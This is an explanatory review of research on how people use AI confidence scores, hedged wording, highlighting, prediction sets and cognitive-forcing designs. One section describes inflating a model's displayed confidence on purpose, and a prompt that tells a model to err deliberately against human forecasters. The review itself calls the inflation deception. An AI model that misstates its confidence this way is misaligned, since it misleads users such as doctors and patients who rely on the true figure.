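Ideally, a person accepts the AI's answer when it is more likely to be right than they are. Suppose a dermatologist who is right 70 percent of the time on every kind of mole uses the system with the varying score. If the dermatologist accepts the answers marked 96 percent and relies on their own judgment for the ones marked 64 percent, they make 83 correct decisions, three more than the system makes alone.

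Now suppose the dermatologist is right on 80 percent of the moles that are easy for the system and 60 percent of those that are hard for it. The dermatologist's overall accuracy is still 70 percent, but the system is now more accurate on both halves, so the best policy is to accept all its answers and be right 80 percent of the time. To use the score, the dermatologist therefore has to know their own accuracy on the kind of mole in question, not just their overall accuracy.

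Comparing the two confidences also assumes that the person and the AI make unrelated errors. If malignant and benign moles are equally common, the AI is 80 percent confident in one label and the dermatologist is 70 percent confident in the other, the odds in the AI's favor are

(0.8 / 0.2) ÷ (0.7 / 0.3) = 1.7,

or a 63 percent chance that the AI is right. The calculation fails if both of them reacted to the same misleading patch of color. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information when they were not.

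Few people know their own accuracy well enough to follow the rule. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports an experiment in which 270 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Without help, they were right 64 percent of the time. While working with an AI, 226 of them were more confident in their own answers than their accuracy justified.

People rely less on an AI's answer when they are more confident in their own. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each one-point rise in people's confidence before they saw the AI's answer lowered their odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with their own by about 42 percent. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found a weaker effect when people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. Those who were ten percentage points more confident in their own estimates gave the AI about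 three points less weight.

### Why better-placed trust may not improve decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test of whether confidence scores help. In the study, 72 people each made 40 income predictions, assisted by an AI whose scores the researchers had checked for calibration. Participants answered first, then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Some saw the AI's confidence in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

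People who saw confidence scores switched to the AI much more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, while people who saw no scores switched about equally often regardless of its confidence. Yet the people who saw scores made final predictions that were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the same cases being hard for both people and the AI. When the AI's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few decisions. When its confidence was low, people had good reason to doubt it, but their own predictions were even less accurate. The AI was more accurate than people at every confidence level, and was right 75 percent of the time overall, compared with 65 percent for people. The experiment had only 72 participants, so it could also have missed a modest improvement.

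The researchers had tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status, the most informative fact, from the AI. Hiding it made little difference, perhaps because the AI was almost as accurate without that fact.

A much larger experiment found that people benefited from an AI's probabilities but didn't make full use of them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to classify factual statements as true or false, sometimes showing them a calibrated probability from GPT-4o that the statement was true. The plan for the second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight statements under every condition.

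People who saw the probabilities were significantly more accurate than people without AI. But when the AI was confident, they would have been even more accurate if they had just followed it. The researchers attributed this almost entirely to participants trusting their own judgment too much, since participants gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight. Showing three levels instead of exact probabilities made no significant difference, so the exact number seems to have added little.

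The score was most useful for deciding which claims people should judge. The best policy let the AI decide whenever it was confident and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's probabilities for those claims had no significant further benefit. (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a related design in which withholding inaccurate predictions from clinicians partly restored their accuracy.) In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, people would still judge some claims under the best policy, but the policy would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

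### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's confidence scores are wrong. In their first experiment, 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. The researchers varied only the confidence it displayed.

| Average displayed confidence | AI advice adopted | Gain in accuracy over first answers | People who noticed the bias |
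|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 28.6% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26.2% |

Scores that were too high led people to accept more wrong advice, and scores that were too low led them to reject more correct advice. A ten-point bias removed roughly 40 percent of the benefit of having the AI.

In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and showed them which answers were right during a practice phase. About three-quarters now recognized the bias. But the participants also trusted the AI's answers less, even though the answers were as accurate as before, and their final decisions were no better than those of people who hadn't been told.

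It is easier to notice when a system's overall accuracy falls short of what its maker promised than when its confidence scores for single answers are too high. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found in 2019 that people's trust depended on both the accuracy they were told and the accuracy they observed, and that the observed accuracy could change how much the stated figure influenced them. With scores for single answers, one wrong answer at 80 percent is no evidence of overconfidence, and people would have to sort many answers by score to see a pattern.

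### How the AI's confidence changes people's own

An AI's confidence can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions, though the effect on a single decision may be small. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

In *As Confidence Aligns*, participants made 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI whose confidence averaged 80 percent, and 40 more alone. Their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to 80 percent while they worked with the AI and stayed closer afterward, although they had become no more accurate. For the 201 people who were overconfident but less confident than the AI, moving toward its confidence level made their calibration worse. The lasting change was not significant among people who learned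 after each prediction whether they had been right.

Nobody in the experiment went through all three stages without an AI, so practice may account for some of the drift. But a later study that did compare different displays also found a lasting effect. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed an immature type associated with cancer. They first practiced with correct answers, then with an AI that was right 94 percent of the time, and finally took a test alone. The researchers showed each person one of three versions of the AI's output:

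- its original probabilities, which were far too cautious for so accurate a system
- recalibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0 or 100 percent
- its answers without any probabilities

Only the overcautious version improved people's own calibration. The calibration error of those who used it fell from 0.063 to 0.041 (0 is perfect), while the other groups' barely changed. They gave fewer extreme estimates than before, but they did not improve significantly more than the other groups at telling the two kinds of cell apart. An accurate, well-calibrated AI has to be nearly certain most of the time, which makes it a poor example for a beginner who should be less certain. The experiment did not test whether the better-calibrated beginners later relied on AI more appropriately.

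### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

If people misuse accurate confidence scores, a designer could alter the scores to compensate. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) first modeled how people respond to advice, using about 7,900 decisions from 246 people, who dated paintings, recognized cities, detected sarcasm or predicted incomes. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and it was right about 80 percent of the time.

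People adjusted their first answer only about half the time. The researchers therefore trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would adjust it at all, and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. The displayed confidence was

g(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sign(A)(α|A| + β))),

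where A is the original confidence expressed as log-odds. With α = 1 and β = 0, nothing changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 60 percent becomes 80 percent, and 90 percent becomes 96 percent. The recommended answer is always the same. The values they settled on included a large β, so even the least certain advice came with fairly high confidence.

New participants, 50 per task, saw the altered scores, and accuracy improved on most of the four tasks. Among British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities than with the original scores. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = .009).

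However, the advice was more accurate on every task (78 to 90 percent) than participants working alone (64 to 73 percent). The gains were also larger on tasks where the advice was better. The results therefore fit participants becoming more willing to accept advice in general, and give no sign that they became better at telling good advice from bad. Exaggerating the confidence of a less accurate adviser could do harm, as the overconfident scores did in the city experiment by Li and colleagues.

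Language models allow more elaborate adjustments. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to work out whether human forecasters are likely to estimate too high or too low on a question, and then deliberately err in the opposite direction.

### Scores that fit people's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that calibrated scores can make the best decisions unreachable for a reasonable person. They assume that such a person becomes more willing to act, never less, as their own confidence and the AI's go up. Filling in numbers for a small example from their proof shows the problem. Imagine 600 moles, 100 in each filled cell of this table, which gives the share that are malignant:

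| Doctor's confidence that the mole is malignant | AI displays 40% | AI displays 50% | AI displays 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since each column averages to the number displayed. The doctor's confidence is informative too, because the malignant share rises from 20 to 50 to 60 percent down the rows. The best policy is to biopsy only the moles in the cells marked 80 percent, which gives 480 correct decisions. But when the AI displays 50 percent, this policy requires a biopsy if the doctor is moderately suspicious and none if the doctor is very suspicious. No sensible doctor would act that way, and a doctor who doesn't can make at most 420 correct decisions.

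The AI's 50 percent causes trouble because it is an average over two groups of moles that the doctor sees differently. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call scores human-aligned if the true chance of the outcome never falls when the person's confidence and the AI's both rise or stay the same. They show that a reasonable person can make the best decisions with such scores. One way to produce them is to calibrate the AI's score separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would display 80 percent to the moderately suspicious doctor and 20 percent to the very suspicious one. For this to work, doctors must state their confidence before they see the score, and there must be enough past cases at every confidence level to calibrate it.

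As a first check, they reanalyzed 15,063 decisions on the four kinds of task that Vodrahalli and colleagues had used. Alignment was best for the city photographs, which was also the only task where people using the AI did better than the AI alone. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that alignment was the reason.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and could change their guess after seeing a calibrated AI's confidence. The researchers controlled alignment by biasing which cards people saw. People whose first guess was poor were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess in the better-aligned groups than in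 the worst-aligned group.

That comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment, because the groups also saw different samples of cards. A cleaner test kept the badly aligned group's cards and only recalibrated the AI's scores. Recalibration raised the share of best guesses by about two percentage points, but the evidence was strong only for rounds in which people's first guess was already the best one. It removed just under half of the worst misalignment, so a more thorough correction might achieve more. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit, because perfect alignment lets people learn the best policy from fewer decisions.

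### Deception and adaptation

An AI that displays 80 percent when it has calculated 60 percent misleads its user. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept this and say their method is not ready for practical use. They defend the exaggeration by comparing it to a nudge. People have a poor intuitive grasp of probability, so someone who reads "70 percent" may give it too little weight, and a higher number could bring their response closer to the right one. But a user who tells a patient the number, or weighs it against the cost of an operation, needs the figure the AI calculated.

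The exaggeration may also stop working once people get used to it, which Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, have since shown how quickly people can adapt. Their 200 participants each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly picked the more common color among moving dots, and found out after every trial whether they had been right. The colors were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's scores meant.

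| AI's scores | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high scores meant wrong answers) | 42% | 69% |

When the scores were too high, people accepted 62 percent of the wrong answers at first but only 19 percent by the end. Reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44 percent of the people who saw them never did. A designer who inflates every score can still expect users to discount the scores within an hour's work if they find out which answers were right.

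In practice, users often learn the outcome late or never, and scores separate right answers from wrong ones far less cleanly than in the dots experiment, where an ideal observer could have judged 97 percent of the answers correctly. An exaggeration could therefore last much longer, but only because users can't discover it, which makes the deception worse. Telling them about it is no easy fix either, because people trusted the AI's answers less when Li and colleagues disclosed that its scores were biased.

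Human-aligned scores largely avoid both objections. The number shown to a very suspicious doctor is the true frequency of cancer in moles that make doctors very suspicious, so it isn't deceptive, and a doctor who learns from experience will find it accurate. But the scores depend on what people report, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that people may exaggerate their confidence if they know a system will use it. The doctor's habits may also change, and the scores would then need recalibrating.

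Another option is to change the AI's training rather than adjust its scores. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, Alex Moehring suggested training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using. The systems' errors would then overlap less with people's errors, and a low score would more often mark a case where the person can do better.

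## How should uncertainty be worded, drawn or highlighted?

Uncertainty displays help people catch an AI system's errors when the displays accurately mark the part that is wrong. Hedged wording and confidence labels mostly change how readily people accept an answer. Language models often do not hedge where they are likely to be wrong.

### Hedged answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a made-up AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems like"), and for another, half opened with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a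 plain one.

People got 63.9 percent of the questions right when the AI's answers had no hedges, 67.9 percent with impersonal hedges and 72.8 percent with first-person hedges. Only the first-person hedges produced a statistically significant increase over no hedges. People without the AI did best, at 74.2 percent, which is not surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

The table divides the results by whether the AI was right, and again counts every match with the AI's answer as an acceptance.

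| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Within each group, people accepted fewer hedged answers than plain ones, whether the answers were right or wrong, and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') did not improve. But people who saw first-person hedges on some answers also did better on the plain ones than people who saw no hedges. Perhaps a few hedges reminded them that the system could be wrong. They searched the web more often for hedged answers (34 percent of the time) than for plain ones (23 percent). This breakdown was exploratory,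 and the rows come from separate statistical models, so the comparison between groups is tentative.

First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system again, from 3.25 without hedges to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to avoid the wording that worked best.

Small changes in phrasing can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 percent for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88 percent for "I'm sure it's". All the rates are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be noise, though the gap between "not sure" and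 "sure" is far too large to be.

### What readers infer from an answer

Without hedges, readers have to judge an answer by its prose, and they do so badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had computed internally, which participants could not see.

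The models' internal probability was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' ordinary explanations did not convey the useful information about errors that their internal probabilities contained.

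In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and length of the explanations. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident, as intended, but also when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 percent on this with long explanations and 57 percent with a bare statement of how sure the model was.

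The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This result is simulated, because nobody used a system whose wording always matched its internal probability.

People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, even in that subset. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. As with numeric scores, a warning didn't help people who had no better answer. Participants in the medical experiment could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy.

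### Whether models hedge in the right places

A hedge is informative only if models use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They asked each model each question several times and measured its confidence in a sentence as the share of the other responses that did not contradict it. They then averaged this confidence over every sentence that contained a given phrase, such as "it is likely", to find the level of confidence the phrase stood for in that model's answers.

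These averages differed from the model's confidence in individual sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for new questions of the same kind, and by 0.12 to 0.29 for questions of a different kind. So a reader who had learned what "it is likely" meant in a model's history answers could misjudge the phrase in its science answers.

Most models ranked their phrases fairly consistently across sets of questions, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Readers can therefore learn much more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it chooses. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predate the leading models of late 2026.

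In tests, newer models differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October the firm had reported rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate does not by itself make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

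### Labels and percentages in chatbots

A chatbot can also display its confidence beside the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about such displays, surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users and ran an experiment with 5,151 more.

The people interviewed all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a score of 85 percent as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. People who think the system has already checked its answer will probably check it less themselves than people who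 read the score as a chance of error.

In the survey, about 95 percent of people said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, most often by looking online. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. People probably verify answers less often than they report. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people said they had used the linked sources for 64 to 72 percent of answers, but they clicked on a link for only 31 to 35 percent.

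In the experiment, each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with hedged or confident wording, or none of these.

People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. They rated right answers 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63, so the confidence level the researchers chose affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, although most of the people interviewed had preferred percentages.

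Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a significant difference to their trust. But a confidence display is meant to help people before they know the truth, so the small effects at that stage are better evidence that such displays have little influence, at least on people who see one only once. Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell further when a wrong answer had been marked as high-confidence, which gives developers a reason to prefer cautious labels.

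### Why an unlikely word need not be a wrong one

Highlighting can mark the particular words that may be wrong, whereas a single label covers the whole answer. The easiest way to choose which words to highlight is by the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) when generating it.

A low probability often means only that there were several good ways to continue. Suppose a model is naming a variable in a program and gives "total" a probability of 40 percent, "result" 35 percent and "sum" 25 percent. All three names would work, but a display that highlights every token below 69 percent would mark whichever one the model chose. The same display can miss a wrong number if that number is common in similar code.

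Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this method with highlighting the tokens a programmer would probably need to change. They had 30 programmers correct three short programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model, each with a different display. One program, a base-7 converter, added an unwanted zero to every result. Highlights based on probability fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", while the highlights for likely edits marked only the zero.

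| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests that the finished program passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights for likely edits than with highlights for low-probability tokens. Their advantage over programmers with no highlights fell just short of significance, and the study was too small to establish a difference in tests passed. It also tested likely-edit highlighting under best-case conditions, because the researchers had watched other programmers correct the same three programs and highlighted what at least four out of six had changed. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet.

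Highlighting also helped people who used AI to search for facts. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the car with more cargo space for its length, using either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. For one car, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Almost half the people using the tool chose wrongly on that task, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023).

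In a second experiment, colors showed the model's confidence in parts of its answer. People noticed more errors and made more accurate decisions, with little change in other outcomes. The task suited highlighting because the error was a single figure that people could look up again. Highlighting can also make people too suspicious. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which marking uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

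### Whole answers, steps and words

A more detailed display doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display. Another saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the claims for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw words shaded by token probability. As before, the table counts every answer that matched the AI's as an acceptance.

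| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| Each step of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI significantly more often than people who saw no uncertainty display, and the increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Perhaps an answer with only a few dark words looked reliable. None of the displays significantly changed overall accuracy.

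The diagram of reasoning steps made people check less. They clicked on links for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for people who saw no uncertainty display, and did fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without outside sources. If so, they judged it no better than people without the diagram did, and not measurably worse.

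The displays differed in the source of their scores as well as their level of detail. The scores for whole answers and steps were the model's self-reported confidence, while the shading was based on token probabilities. The researchers did not select answers with accurate uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of existing systems. Inaccurate scores may therefore explain the lack of improvement as much as the design of the displays does.

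Some errors are contradictions between parts of an answer rather than mistakes in a single word or step. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark the doubtful parts of long AI answers before designing their tool, *U-Lens*. One participant noticed that an answer described something as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968, though either sentence might look fine alone.

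U-Lens gathers uncertain material into a ranked list of things to check, explains the concern about each one and suggests what to do. In a test, 18 people with limited time to verify an answer checked more efficiently with U-Lens than with ordinary confidence cues, and found the work less demanding. The tool combines several features, so the test can't show which helped.

### Pictures of uncertainty

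When an AI system estimates a quantity, a quantile dot plot can show the range of likely values using dots that each represent an equal chance. If 20 dots represent the possible price of a house and three lie below $300,000, the chance of a price that low is 15 percent. Kim and colleagues note that Snehal Prabhudesai and colleagues found such plots made people slow down and think more analytically about an AI's house valuations.

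Exact probabilities may matter less than designers expect. Most of the programmers Vasconcelos and colleagues interviewed preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they thought could be distracting. In the earlier experiment on true and false statements, people did about as well with three levels of confidence as with exact probabilities.

### Prediction sets

An AI system can also show its uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing these sets so that they contain the right answer at a guaranteed rate, such as 90 percent.

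Suppose developers have 99 photographs of moles with known diagnoses. For each one, they note the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, then sort these probabilities from highest to lowest. The 90th is the cutoff. If it is 15 percent, the system will list every diagnosis to which it gives at least 15 percent:

| Model's probabilities for a new mole | Diagnoses shown |
|---|---|
| Harmless mole 92%, melanoma 5%, other growth 3% | Harmless mole |
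| Harmless mole 48%, melanoma 40%, other growth 12% | Harmless mole, melanoma |
| Melanoma 45%, harmless mole 35%, other growth 20% | All three |

If the new mole comes from the same population as the other 99, the probability the model gives its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of reaching the cutoff. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce larger sets.

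However, the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 moles are harmless and 100 are malignant. Sets that contain the right diagnosis for 855 of the harmless moles and only 45 of the malignant ones would still achieve 90 percent overall but miss 55 of the 100 cancers. Developers can set a separate cutoff for each diagnosis if they have enough past cases of each.

In a preregistered randomized trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*) found that people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. Conformal sets probably help because their size varies. Smaller sets narrow the choice in easy cases, and larger ones show people which cases are hard. This comparison doesn't establish that a set is better than a single answer with a confidence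 score.

Another experiment, published by Dongping Zhang and colleagues in 2024, did compare conformal sets with the model's top answer. For people labeling easy images, the sets were no better and sometimes worse. They were most useful for images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that nobody has defined the best way to use a prediction set. A doctor who sees the set "harmless mole, melanoma" can't tell whether the probability of melanoma is 16 percent or 80 percent. The set for the first mole in the table omits melanoma, although a 5 percent chance of cancer could justify a biopsy. People can weigh calibrated probabilities against the harm of each mistake, but with a set they have to decide whether to trust it completely, choose freely within it or treat its size as a warning. If they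 choose only from the set, they also can't use their own knowledge to pick the right answer when the set omits it.

### Explaining why a model is unsure

People can't tell from a confidence score what to check. Jingyi Sun and colleagues, in work collected in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, developed a way to explain in ordinary language where a fact-checking model's uncertainty comes from. If an explanation identified two documents that give different dates for the same event, for example, a reader would know to check which date is right.

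The evidence that such explanations improve decisions is still weak. They made no clear difference in the fact-checking experiment by Warren, Sun and colleagues, perhaps because all the participants also had the source documents. They could be more useful with long answers, when readers don't have time to check every source.

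## Does making people think first reduce overreliance, and who benefits?

People often accept fewer of an AI system's wrong answers when a design makes them think before they see or accept its advice. But they also tend to make less use of its right answers, so their decisions may be no more accurate overall. Findings conflict on who benefits most.

Researchers call this approach cognitive forcing, and it comes from medicine. Many diagnostic errors happen because a doctor settles on a familiar pattern too early, despite knowing enough to do better. In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry described ways to prevent this. Teaching can warn doctors about such biases in advance, but a forcing strategy interrupts the decision itself, with a checklist, a pause before the final diagnosis or a request to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites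 studies in which such interruptions improved diagnosis more than teaching did, and applies the idea to AI advice.

### Advice on request, a first answer or a wait

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor, but it missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw this advice immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

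- With advice on request, people had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- With an own answer first, they made a choice alone and could then revise it.
- With an enforced wait, they spent 30 seconds looking at a message that the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how people did at finding the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
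| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

Buçinca and colleagues do not report the third row, but it follows from the first two. Forcing made people more than three times as likely to be correct when the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those meals. It also lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. Because the AI was usually right, the gain and the loss roughly canceled out. On these figures, forcing raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only slightly, from 30 to 26 percent, and the change was not significant.

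Discrimination (d') rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 on these numbers. But the calculation counts every match with the AI as an acceptance, so some of that rise could simply reflect people relying more on their own answers. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but those two differences were not significant. The people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system least. Buçinca and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between what works and what people will accept. Catching the AI's mistakes could also have lowered people's trust, since someone who has just noticed several errors has good reason to trust the AI less.

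Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret cognitive forcing as reducing the effort people save by accepting the AI's answer without thought, because people who have already worked out an answer have done much of the work of checking the AI's. Miller objects that the explanation people then see still covers only the AI's choice, so it doesn't help them compare the alternatives. Fischer and Schraffenberger point out in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is no simple way to measure how much people think, so it is also hard to confirm that forcing makes them think more.

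### Disclaimers and unfinished answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three lighter interventions on advice from GPT-4o. One added a fixed request to verify the information. Another highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The third gave an argument for an answer without stating the answer, so people had to work it out. The 400 participants each answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Half of the LSAT advice was wrong.

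The table covers LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = .04). That result needs replication because it was one of 12 such comparisons, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars, and the same sentence appeared under right and wrong advice, so it couldn't help people tell them apart. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a permanent warning, and each participant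 saw this one only four times.

In the jar task, the implicit version left out the last step of the calculation. The share of people who moved at all toward the advice fell from 91 to 67 percent when the advice was better than their own estimate, and from 85 to 57 percent when it wasn't. Some people probably decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

Everyone in this experiment, including the people who saw ordinary advice, first answered without help. Most experiments on appropriate reliance also require this, so their comparison groups already receive a mild form of cognitive forcing. People who go straight to a chatbot skip that step and may accept more wrong answers than these experiments suggest.

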